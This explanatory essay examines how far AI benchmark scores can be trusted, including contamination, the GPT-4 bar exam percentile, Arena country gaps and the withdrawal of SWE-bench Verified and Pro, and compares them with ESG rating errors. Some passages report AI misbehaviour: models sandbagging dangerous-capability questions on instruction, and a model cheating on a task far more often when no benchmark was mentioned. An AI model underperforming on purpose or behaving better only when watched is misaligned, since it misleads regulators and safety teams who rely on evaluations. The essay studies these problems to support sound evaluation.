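In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on criticism of benchmarks. They concluded that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited" to provide, alone or even primarily, the assurances about safety and ability that policymakers want. The researchers all work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, but state that their views aren't the Commission's official position.

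They sorted the problems into nine groups, which range from poor documentation and contamination to commercial pressure and tests that have become too easy. Several of the findings they collected bear directly on inflated scores:

- Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with the scripts needed to reproduce their results. No more than ten had repeated their tests or reported statistical significance.
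- Of 30 models in another study, only nine had reports of how far their training data overlapped with the test data.
- In 2023, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, if they had appeared before 5 September 2021. It solved none of the easy ones added later.

The Codeforces result is unusually good evidence of memorisation because the site had rated both sets of problems as easy. A drop in scores from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro is less clear evidence, since it could come from harder tasks.

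The review can't show how common these faults are. Eriksson and colleagues followed citations from one well-known critique and kept only publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. They left out papers that introduced or simply used a benchmark, and describe this exclusion as a central limitation. An official can still use the review as a list of things to check before relying on a score.

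Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, matters more to regulators than to buyers. A developer might arrange it to avoid regulation. In a 2024 experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous subjects while answering harmless ones normally, and the models did so. The researchers also trained models to hit a chosen score. This shows that the low scores a developer would want under the AI Act are easy to produce, but not that any developer has submitted one.

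### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Eriksson and colleagues discuss professional exams, among other tests, and quote two critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who said that lawyers don't "answer bar exam questions all day". The best-known exam result dates from March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4 and said it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. The exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks.

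Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined where GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking came from. The ranking matched figures for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and they score well below candidates as a whole. Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups of candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays and writing tasks |
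|---|---|---|
| February candidates | Near the 90th percentile | Not estimated |
| July candidates | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time candidates | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned how the essays had been graded, so the total may also be somewhat too high. But most of the fall from the 90th percentile comes from changing who GPT-4 is compared with. The 90th-percentile claim left out that the comparison was with people who took the exam in February.

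The result reached official texts in a weaker form. In his 2023 year-end report on the federal courts, US Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that AI could apparently "even pass the bar exam". The re-analysis hardly affects his statement because he left out the "top 10%" figure, which would have needed a correction.

A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI offers a way to separate such claims. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, advise policymakers to work out what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the evidence connects the two. For the last step they list five questions:

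- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Does it agree with an established standard?
- Does it measure the intended ability, or something else such as skill at taking tests?
- Do the results carry over to other settings?
- What happens when people interpret the results and act on them?

By this method, GPT-4's result is fair evidence that the model could pass the exam, poor evidence that it would beat nine in ten new candidates, and very little evidence of whether it could do a lawyer's job.

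Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a similar example, GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer advanced multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They want more evidence before extending the claim to other sciences or to open-ended questions, and they find little support for the claim that the model can reason at a graduate level in general. They describe these judgments as subjective.

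The method catches inflated claims better than inflated scores. If a model had memorised the GPQA answers, its high score would still seem to support the narrowest claim, unless the official also asked how the developer had obtained the score.

The brief overstates the role of benchmarks in EU law when it says that the AI Act "already uses benchmark performance to classify AI risk levels". Article 51 does provide for this, but in practice the presumption based on computing power comes first, and scores matter mainly when a developer contests the result.

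### The gap between American and Chinese models

A reference report can carry a score to people who never look at a leaderboard. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, part of an annual series of AI statistics, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 9.26% in January 2024 and by only 1.70% in February 2025.

These percentages express the difference between two Arena ratings as a share of the rating. For example, a model rated 1385 is 23 points, or about 1.7%, above one rated 1362. The percentage is arbitrary because only differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same lead would be about 1.0%.

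Expected win rates are easier to interpret. If the best Chinese model had a rating of about 1150 in January 2024, a lead of 9.26% was about 106 points, which gives the best American model an expected win rate of 65%. The later lead of 23 points gives 53%, so Arena's voters had gone from clearly favoring the American model to rating the two countries' best models nearly even.

The gap uses only one model from each country, so whether Arena's known problems would change it depends on which models they affected. Meta's score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick came too late for the 2025 edition, and wouldn't have changed the American figure anyway because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher.

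Private testing is a more serious concern. By the earlier estimate, picking the best of 27 equally good variants adds about 22 points, almost the whole 23-point American lead. If only the American leader had gained that much from selection, the two leaders would in truth have been practically level. If only the Chinese leader had, the true American lead would have been about twice as large. In either case, new votes after release would have removed part of the error.

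However, selection can't plausibly explain a lead of more than 100 points, so the narrowing is much better established than the size of the remaining gap. The *AI Index* found a similar trend on benchmarks that don't use votes. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Both are old public tests, and contamination raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's, so some of the narrowing on these tests may not be real.

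The 2026 edition put the American lead on Arena at 2.7% in March 2026, up from 1.7%. With ratings around 1450, a 2.7% lead is about 39 points, or an expected win rate of 56%. The increase of roughly 16 points, which compares different pairs of models, is smaller than the 17-point gap between Cohere's identical copies, so it doesn't by itself show that the United States had pulled ahead again.

There appears to be no count of how many speeches, official documents or testimonies have repeated these percentages, or of how many named Arena. Omitting the name matters because it turns a statement about which of two chatbots website visitors preferred into one about which country has better AI.

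### When a high score is a warning

Developers also use benchmarks to decide whether their own models are too dangerous to release without more safeguards. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly for this purpose. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included Model Autonomy as a risk category, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of that category's "Medium" level. OpenAI warned that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of that level.

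The company had good reason to worry about scores that were too low. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the cleaned-up version with the same harness. The new version had a larger share of easy tasks, but average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing impossible tasks accounted for part of the increase. A safety team that looked only at the original benchmark would have seen a score about half as high and might have underestimated the model's ability.

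In 2026, after finding faults in SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI wrote that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of what models can do, "misrepresenting safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI gave no example of a faulty score changing a release decision.

The effect of an error depends on what the test measures.

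| What the test measures | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers | The developer adds safeguards or delays a model that doesn't need it | The developer releases a dangerous model with too few safeguards |
| Safe behaviour, such as following instructions not to cheat | The developer misses unsafe behaviour | The developer delays or retrains a model that was safe enough |

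Contamination therefore tends to make a developer more cautious when the test measures a dangerous ability. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards at a score of 70%. The contaminated model in the earlier example would need them because it scored 70%, although its real ability was 60%. Customers would get a slower release or a more restricted product, but the model would pose no added danger.

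Overly strict tests have the opposite effect and lower a model's score. A model that failed all the known faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified could score at most 83.6%. If a company had set its warning level at 85%, such a model could never reach it, however capable it became. A real score can contain both kinds of error, so a safety team can't assume that flaws in a benchmark will only make warnings come too early.

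Contamination can also hide how fast a dangerous ability is growing. By the earlier formula for contamination, if two successive models have memorised the same share c of a benchmark, the change in score is

(1 − c) × the change in ability

If two versions of a model have each memorised a quarter of a benchmark, and ability rises from 40% to 60% between them, the score rises from 55% to 70%. Both scores overstate ability, but the 15-point gain understates the real gain of 20 points. This matters for OpenAI because its framework called for repeated testing before, during and after training to catch any significant change. If the newer version had memorised more of the benchmark than the older one, the scores could instead overstate the gain.

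Inflated scores for safe behaviour are more dangerous, because the developer may rely on them when deciding to release a model. In the small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark. A company that required honest behaviour in at least 90% of runs would have passed the model based on the second figure but not the first. One task can't establish how the model behaves in general, but it shows how a safety score could be accurate for the test and far too high for ordinary use.

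General progress can also raise safety scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and others, which found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general abilities. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. More capable models may really be safer in some of these ways, since a model that knows more will make fewer false statements. But a developer could also present an ordinary gain in knowledge as a gain in safety while other dangerous behaviour stayed the same or got worse, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

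## What do errors in ESG ratings show about faulty numbers?

Nobody appears to have published a study of how AI buyers reacted when a model's score changed but the model didn't. Finance researchers have found several cases in which a company's ESG rating, a commercial grade of its environmental, social and governance record, changed without any change in the company itself.

An ESG rating agency collects hundreds of facts about a company, such as its greenhouse gas emissions and labour practices, scores them, and combines the scores into one figure. It takes the facts from the company's own reports, regulatory filings, the media and questionnaires it sends the company, and fills the gaps with estimates. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) dates the first agency to 1983, and early customers included religious investors. Large financial companies such as MSCI, Morningstar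 and S&P Global have since bought many of the early agencies. Fund managers use the ratings to choose shares, index companies use them to decide which companies qualify for a "sustainable" index, and anyone can look up some of them on Yahoo! Finance.

### Why the raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Different agencies' credit ratings, which grade how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

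To find the causes, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency turned its category scores into a total. They could then split the disagreement into three parts:

- Measurement accounts for 56%. Two agencies both grade labour practices, for example, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Scope accounts for 38%. One agency grades lobbying and another leaves it out.
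- Weighting accounts for 6%. Two agencies grade the same things but attach different importance to them.

The six ESG rating agencies would still disagree nearly as much if they all used the same weights. Similar differences in measurement occur in AI. For example, Anthropic and Meta published very different AutomationBench scores for Claude Opus 5.

The exact split depends on how the indicators are sorted. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, the agencies would have nothing in common and all of the disagreement would come from scope. But the researchers got similar results using an accounting standards body's categories, and again with data from 2017, so the ranking of the three causes seems fairly secure.

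Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect". A company that gets a high score from an agency in one category tends to get high scores from that agency in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for differences between companies and between categories. Perhaps analysts who already think well of a company read unclear evidence in its favour, though the researchers suggest only that the way agencies organise their work may be responsible. High scores from one agency in ten categories are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate judgements would be. Arena takes a simple precaution against this kind of error by hiding the models' names until people have voted.

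### Old ratings that keep changing

An ESG rating for a past year can change later, though users would expect it to stay the same. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two downloads of ratings from one large agency, Refinitiv, made in September 2018 and September 2020. Both covered the same companies in the same years, 2011 to 2017. In the second download, the median rating was 18% lower and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only about 70% of the companies in the top tenth in the first download were still there in the second.

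Refinitiv had introduced a new method in April 2020 and applied it to past years too. Among other changes, companies now got zero instead of half marks for a fact they didn't report. That rule is defensible, but the new scores changed whether shares in highly rated companies appeared to do better, which matters to investors. In the original data, companies' environmental and social scores had no detectable relation to their later returns, but in the rewritten data, companies with scores one standard deviation higher went on to return 0.94 percentage points more a year. Investors couldn't have earned that extra return by following the rewritten ratings, because those ratings didn't exist at the time.

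Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect that the rewriting had a commercial motive. Agencies compete for investors' business partly on how well their ratings predict returns, and the companies whose environmental and social scores rose in the rewriting tended to have shares that had done well in the year concerned. This is consistent with a commercial motive but doesn't prove one. Companies that report a lot may differ from those that report little in ways that affect their share prices, and a rule that penalises companies for reporting little could then produce the same pattern by accident.

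Refinitiv kept rewriting its historical ratings after the announced change. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of them changed, mostly by small amounts, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying facts for only 6% of companies. Some of these changes could be harmless, because Refinitiv ranks companies against their peers and a correction to one company can shift the others' ratings. The researchers attribute most of the changes to how Refinitiv combined the facts, which it had revised. In March 2020, Refinitiv had assured customers that it wouldn't alter scores more than three years old. In January 2021, it began selling dated copies of its ratings as an additional subscription.

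Anyone who studies AI scores needs dated copies too, because developers' pages can change without notice, as OpenAI's Terminal-Bench table for GPT-6 Astra did.

### How noise hides an effect

Even a rating that nobody rewrites contains errors, and these have a predictable effect on research. Suppose that companies' true quality has variance V, and that a rating equals true quality plus a random error with variance U. Suppose also that each extra point of true quality raises some outcome, such as the return on the company's shares, by β. A researcher can't observe true quality, so the researcher compares the outcome with the rating. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of the outcome and the rating, divided by the variance of the rating:

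β × V / (V + U)

The error spreads the ratings out without changing the outcomes, so a one-point difference in rating appears to matter less than a one-point difference in quality does. If the variance of true quality (V) and the variance of the error (U) are both 100, the researcher will find half the true effect. More data won't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value.

Berg, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Confusion and Stock Returns*, correct for this with the help of a second agency. If the second agency's errors are unrelated to the first's, the two ratings move together only because both reflect true quality. The covariance between them is therefore V, with no error in it. The researcher divides the covariance of the outcome and the second rating, which is βV, by the covariance of the two ratings, and gets

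βV / V = β

In practice they used several other agencies at once. Their sample covered 1,297 companies and seven agencies from 2015 to 2020. The table gives the estimated effect of each agency's rating on the next month's returns. Only the change from one column to the next matters here.

| Agency | Before correction | After correction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainalytics | 0.023 | 0.038 | 1.6 |
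| S&P Global | 0.011 | 0.019 | 1.8 |
| MSCI | 0.012 | 0.024 | 2.0 |
| ISS | 0.009 | 0.026 | 3.0 |
| Refinitiv | 0.007 | 0.021 | 3.0 |
| Truvalue Labs | 0.001 | 0.065 | 95.1 |
| Moody's | −0.003 | 0.021 | −7.0 |

The last two ratios aren't much use, because both uncorrected estimates were indistinguishable from zero and dividing by a number near zero gives unstable results. The median ratio across all agencies and return periods was 2.1. By the formula, V/(V + U) is then about 0.48, so roughly half the variation in a typical rating was noise.

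All this depends on the agencies making separate mistakes. Let W be the covariance between the two agencies' errors. The two ratings now move together partly because they share errors, and the corrected estimate becomes

β × V / (V + W)

If V and U are both 100 and W is 50, the correction raises the estimate from half the true effect to two-thirds of it. If the second agency copied the first, W equals U and the correction doesn't change the estimate. Agencies could easily share an error if several of them use a false emissions figure published by a company, or if they fill gaps in the data by the same method.

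Berg, Kölbel and colleagues checked whether different sets of agencies led to the same corrected estimate, and dropped agencies until the estimates agreed. They had to drop Moody's in most cases, and think correlated errors are the most likely reason. The check works when some agencies share an error and others don't. If all seven agencies had the same error to the same degree, every set would give the same wrong estimate and the ratings would pass the check.

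Using one AI benchmark to correct another in this way may not work, because a model trained on the public web may have memorised answers to both. Contamination can also make the estimated effect of each point too large, whereas random noise makes it too small. If every model has memorised a quarter of a benchmark, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 7.5. A researcher would then attribute the effect of a 10-point difference in ability to a 7.5-point difference in score, and overstate the effect of each point by a third.

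The model is also limited because it assumes errors in a rating don't affect the outcome. That can't be right if investors buy shares because of the rating, since the errors then influence what they buy. Researchers can measure this influence by finding an error and watching what investors do.

### A scale turned upside down

Sustainalytics, an agency that rates companies from 0 to 100, changed its method so that the number measured risk and a low score, rather than a high one, was good. Professional subscribers could get the new ratings from September 2018, but Morningstar's website and Yahoo! Finance didn't switch until October 2019. When they did, thousands of American companies seemed to become much worse overnight. Microsoft went from 75 to 13.8, although both were good ratings.

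Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, used the switch as a natural experiment, a real event that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Of the 2,310 companies in their sample, 94% had a lower number after it. If Sustainalytics had only inverted the scale, each company's change would have been

(100 − old rating) − old rating = 100 − 2 × old rating

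A company rated 55 under the old system would have lost 10 points and one rated 80 would have lost 60, so the highest-rated companies would have appeared to fall furthest. Herman Miller, a furniture maker, had the largest fall in rating in the sample, even though its rank rose from third to first.

The researchers compared share returns in the three months before and after the switch, adjusting for each industry's monthly performance. For every standard deviation a company's number fell, its monthly return was 1.08 percentage points lower than its usual relation to the market would predict. By November, the quarter of companies whose numbers fell most had returned about 2.5 percentage points less than the rest. The difference had disappeared by the end of February 2020.

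Sustainalytics had also reassessed companies' risks, so some of the falls may have reflected real bad news. To account for this, the researchers looked only at companies whose number had fallen but whose rank among all companies had stayed the same or improved, about half the sample. The effect was about as large for these companies.

Small investors seem to have done much of the selling. On Robinhood, a share-trading app, the number of users who held a company's shares fell by 8% of the average for each standard deviation that its ESG rating fell. Mutual funds, which professional managers run, didn't change their holdings.

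This is good evidence, though it rests on one event. The size of a company's fall depended heavily on its old rating, so anything else that hurt highly rated companies that autumn could look like a reaction to the switch. But returns on the two groups of companies hadn't differed in the preceding months, and allowing for changes in MSCI's ratings made no difference. The Robinhood figures also suggest that people misread the number.

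The researchers' interpretation of the event has changed over the years. Their 2021 draft, *The Salience of ESG Ratings for Stock Pricing* (Pelizzon, Rzeznik and Weiss-Hanley), used investors' confusion mainly to show that a preference for sustainable companies can move share prices even when nothing about the companies has changed. It estimated the effect at 1.12 points and found that institutions such as pension funds hadn't reacted, while short sellers, who profit when prices fall, had traded against the confused investors.

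In the 2022 version of the study, the source of the figures above, Rzeźnik and colleagues found no change in institutions' holdings. In the abstract's latest revision, from September 2025, they focused on the misreading itself and reported that institutions, as well as short sellers, had traded against small investors. *Management Science* has since published the study. According to Schulich School of Business' *New Schulich study finds blind reliance on ESG ratings*, a June 2026 announcement from Rzeźnik's university, the professionals' trades helped prices return to normal. The estimate of the price effect barely changed between the 2021 and 2022 versions, but the account of who traded against small investors has changed since then, which makes that account less reliable.

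### Better ratings for the same behaviour

The second natural experiment concerns professional investors, and here the ratings went up. Refinitiv grades a company by comparing it with others in its industry:

score = (companies that did worse + ½ × companies that did the same) / all companies compared

Suppose a company beats 40 of the 100 companies in its group. It also counts as tied with itself, which adds half a point, so its score is 40.5/100, or about 41%. If Refinitiv then adds 100 smaller companies and the first company beats 80 of them, its score rises to 120.5/200, or about 60%, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

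Something very similar happened in 2015, when Refinitiv began to expand its American coverage from about 1,000 large companies to about 3,000. *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?* (Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi, 2023) found that the ratings of companies already on the list rose by 19.3 points on average. Two other agencies' ratings of the same companies showed no such jump. The paper then tested whether ESG funds, which promise to invest with ESG criteria in mind, had become more likely than ordinary funds to hold the companies with raised ratings, relative to companies that had just joined the list.

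They had, by 1.02 percentage points, and by 3.44 points for funds that follow an index. The companies hadn't behaved better, at least on the measures the researchers checked, which included toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions and violations of environmental and social rules.

The Thomson Reuters Global ESG Index, for instance, might require category scores above 50% and then weight the companies that pass either equally or by market value. The company in the example would be excluded with a score of 41% and included with a score of 60%, but a further rise to 80% would not change how much of its stock the fund buys.

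*Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?*, the final version of the study, confirms this pattern. A mechanical rise in a company's rating made ESG funds more likely to select it, but funds that already held it didn't buy more. The 2023 draft attributed the effect mostly to index funds, but in the final version it also appears among funds whose managers choose shares themselves, especially those with less money under management, lower fees and more companies to follow. These managers could have spotted the mechanical rise, but probably had little time to check.

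The effect may be smaller than the earlier draft suggested. Altiorem's *Do investors respond to mechanical changes in ESG ratings*, a summary of a later draft, puts it at about 20% of an average selection probability of 0.015. That would mean 18 selections instead of 15 for every 1,000 possible pairings of a fund and a company. The two drafts may define selection differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

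The comparison companies are a weak point, because they were smaller than the companies whose ratings rose. If ESG funds had moved towards large companies in 2016 for some other reason, and ordinary funds hadn't, the result would look the same. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only companies with similar ratings from another agency, but that doesn't make the companies similar in size.

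### What other rating changes did

In a third case, small investors again reacted differently from professionals. MSCI bought a rival's ratings business in 2010 and changed the method, which raised some companies' ratings and lowered others'. Companies with raised ratings gained 16.9% more individual shareholders, according to Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets*, an article by one of the researchers who studied the change. Companies with lowered ratings didn't lose a significant number, and institutions didn't react to raised or lowered ratings. The same team puts the gain at about 26% in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors*. Neither article explains why the figures differ, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

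Small investors ignored the lowered ratings in that case but sold after the apparent downgrades of 2019. The circumstances were quite different in 2019, when the new numbers appeared on popular free websites and many fell by tens of points.

Evidence on the effects of ordinary rating changes, which may reflect real news about a company, is mixed. The asset manager Mirova describes a replication of an earlier study that had found returns 1.2% a month lower after MSCI downgrades. After the replicators corrected errors in the method, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, did find a slow effect, with returns 2.37% lower than expected in the year after a downgrade. They conclude that fund managers use ratings mainly to comply with their funds' ESG rules, and don't treat a new rating as news about the company. They found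 no significant effect on companies' later investment.

### Do investors really rely on the ratings?

Researchers at the London School of Economics' Grantham Research Institute think regulators have exaggerated how much investors depend on ESG ratings. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues argue that officials in the EU and India have modelled their rules on those for credit ratings, which work differently. A credit rating largely determines what a borrower pays, and the collapse of wrongly rated debt helped to bring down major institutions in 2008. Investors consider an ESG rating alongside a company's finances, management and competitors. In a 2020 survey, about 55% of investors said they used ESG ratings to judge companies' ESG performance, and roughly as many said they used direct contact with the company.

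Choi and colleagues cite a Deutsche Bank survey in which 26% of respondents called commercial ESG ratings a major input and 44% a minor one. For *Do Retail Investors Care About ESG Ratings?*, Janssen and Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,025 small investors in Germany. About two-thirds said they owned sustainable funds, but only 6% actively used ESG ratings in their own decisions.

But an investor can depend on a rating without looking at it. A sustainable index fund buys the companies in its index, and the index may exclude companies rated below a cut-off. When it does, the ratings determine what the fund can buy, although Kumar and colleagues write that ESG ratings rarely act as an automatic trigger and don't determine what investors are eligible to buy. The Grantham researchers' point about scale is better supported. Choi and colleagues' sample had 101 ESG funds and 6,852 others, so even a strong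 reaction among ESG funds would involve a small part of the market.

Kumar and colleagues also concede that some large investors rely too heavily on outside ratings. Their argument is therefore mostly about how much harm a bad rating can do, and the natural experiments don't contradict it. A price error that lasts less than five months costs people who sold at the wrong time, but it does far less harm than a financial crisis.

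### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference between AI benchmarks and ESG ratings is that outsiders can often rerun a benchmark, as CAIS did with SWE-Bench Pro, but nobody can rerun the year of company activity that a rating covers. Outsiders can redo an agency's arithmetic, and Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon reproduced the six agencies' totals with an accuracy of 79% to 99%, but the arithmetic was not the main source of disagreement. Some of the facts behind a rating have a true value, such as the tonnes of carbon dioxide a company emitted. Yet even for emissions, Refinitiv's total for the companies that Berg, Fabisik and Sautner studied rose by 27% between two downloads of data for the same years, from 24.4 to 31.0 billion tonnes.

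Outsiders can't reproduce some AI scores. They couldn't rerun tests on the unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick, and they can't run OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE benchmark. These scores are about as hard for a buyer to check as an ESG rating is for an investor.

ESG ratings and AI benchmark scores both rely on information from the party that wants to look good. A developer measures its own launch scores, and a company fills in the rating agency's questionnaire. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found that companies' reported performance on a criterion improved in the same month that an agency gave it more weight. Companies can hardly change their real behaviour that fast, and the researchers found no sign that it changed later. This is gaming in the sense used for benchmarks, since the companies raised their ratings without improving what the ratings should measure.

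ESG rating agencies and Arena differ in who pays them. Investors pay for ESG ratings, while the rated companies generally don't, so a company can't shop around for the most generous agency. Arena sells evaluations to the AI labs whose models it ranks, which makes it more like a credit rating agency, whose customers are the borrowers it grades. AI developers can also shop around by choosing which benchmarks to put in a launch post, an option that companies with ESG ratings don't have. ESG agencies also have conflicts of interest. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner cite research showing that MSCI gave higher ratings to companies connected to it through institutional owners.

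People who use ESG ratings or AI benchmark scores often want a single figure. If an index drops every company below 50%, or a buyer drops every model below 70%, a small error near the cutoff can decide what gets included. The fund study gives some reason to expect inflated AI scores to affect which models reach a shortlist more than how much customers use them afterwards. It can't show how large the effect would be, because an index fund has to buy whatever passes its filter, whereas an AI buyer can try the shortlisted models and reject them all.

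The Sustainalytics result is harder to apply to AI. Small investors could sell within seconds of seeing a number on a website, but a company that has built its software around one model may need weeks to switch to another. Those investors had also misread the direction of the scale, which is a different mistake from believing a score that is ten points too high. Their reaction does show that a published number can change what people do even when what it measures has not changed, and the people most affected were those least able to check it. In AI, those people would presumably be buyers without their own tests, such as the Amsterdam officials who expected to favour the highest-scoring model without knowing what its score meant.

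## Does a correction reach the people who used the number?

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and unfair tests, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. On 8 July it retracted that recommendation because it judged about 30% of Pro's tasks broken. Some developers and leaderboards stopped using the benchmarks within months, but several sites for people choosing a coding model did not. The recommendation of Pro is also still at the top of OpenAI's February post.

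### From Verified to Pro

The February advice was easy to follow because it named a replacement. CAIS switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro that spring, though it said this was because models were nearing the top of older benchmarks, not because their scores were contaminated. In April, The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with benchmark-leading coding and agentic performance* (2026) opened with the model's lead over GPT-5.4 on Pro.

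Verified didn't disappear, though. On 12 February, 11 days before the withdrawal, Epoch AI rebuilt its software for running the benchmark, and was still updating it in March. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the same page still gives its old estimate of the error rate, which is well below OpenAI's count. Epoch AI handled a correction to its own scores better. When models scored much higher with the rebuilt software, it removed the older results from its default graph.

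In mid-June, a guide to choosing models by Digital Applied (2026) called Verified the "industry-standard headline number" and listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on two leaderboards, LLM Stats and Vals AI. CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker* opened with 93.9% for the same model, the score Digital Applied gives for the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. CodingFleet knew about the withdrawal because it had reported on OpenAI's audit.

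These scores deserved more suspicion than the ones that had prompted the withdrawal. Fable 5's score of 95.0% means it passed 475 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had judged 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass, which leaves 418, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of those 82. A very able model might work out some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, and a leaderboard may have repaired some of the tests. But a model that had memorised the fixes would get the same result. Digital Applied wrote that Vals AI had independently confirmed the 95.0%, but a rerun on the same tasks can't rule out memorisation.

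### After the second withdrawal

In July OpenAI asked others to build new benchmarks with tasks written by experienced software developers, but it named no replacement for Pro. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 16 days after the retraction. DataNorth AI's *Claude Opus 5 by Anthropic* summarized the model for prospective customers by listing its price, the length of text it can handle and its 96.0% score on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI had abandoned five months earlier. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5 must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty tasks.

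Developers' launch tables changed more. Of three launches in early September, only one included Pro:

- OpenAI reported six coding results for GPT-6 Astra, and neither Verified nor Pro was among them.
- Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from the company behind the coding agent Devin, has four coding benchmarks and also omits both. Its headline score comes from FrontierCode, which Cognition makes.
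- Anthropic still put Pro first in its summary of Claude Fable 5.1.

Leaderboards had also moved to other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed GPT-6 Astra's place in its coding index to the model's scores on Terminal-Bench, SWE-Atlas-QnA and DeepSWE. In November, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) used FrontierCode 2.0 to compare the two new models' coding.

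| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | OpenAI | Stopped reporting Verified and recommended Pro |
| 6 March | Epoch AI | Updated its software for running Verified |
| Spring | CAIS | Moved its dashboard from Verified to Pro |
| 16 April | The Next Web | Opened its launch report with Pro scores |
| 9 June | CodingFleet | Opened its tracker with a Verified score, then a Pro score |
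| Mid-June | Artificial Analysis | Replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index |
| 16 June | Digital Applied | Ranked models by Verified |
| 8 July | OpenAI | Retracted its recommendation of Pro |
| 24 July or later | DataNorth AI | Summed up Claude Opus 5 with a Verified score |
| Early September | Anthropic | Listed Pro first for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | OpenAI | Reported neither for GPT-6 Astra |
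| 10 September | Cognition | Reported neither for SWE-2 |
| October | Scale AI | Still ranked models on Pro, its own benchmark |

OpenAI's corrections don't fully explain the change in launch tables. Once models score 95% on a benchmark, a developer has little room left to show progress on it and would probably have looked for a harder test anyway. Three launches are also far too few to estimate an industry-wide rate.

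The clearest failure to pass on a correction is on OpenAI's own site. OpenAI's July post retracts the advice it gave in February. But on 5 December 2026, the February post still had the line "We recommend SWE-bench Pro" directly under its title, with no note about the retraction, so a reader who finds only that post gets the withdrawn advice. CAIS hasn't added a note about the retraction to its announcement of the switch to Pro either.

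### Did OpenAI have something to gain?

Some people may ignore a correction because they distrust its source, and OpenAI's timing gives them a reason to distrust it. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported scores on Pro of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a gap of about 159 tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI disowned the benchmark a month later, in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. An Anthropic model had also set the best published score on Verified before OpenAI abandoned that benchmark.

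This was probably not only a tactic. OpenAI wrote in February that it had first seen signs of contamination in its own models, and it published GPT-5.2's memorised answers alongside those from rival models.

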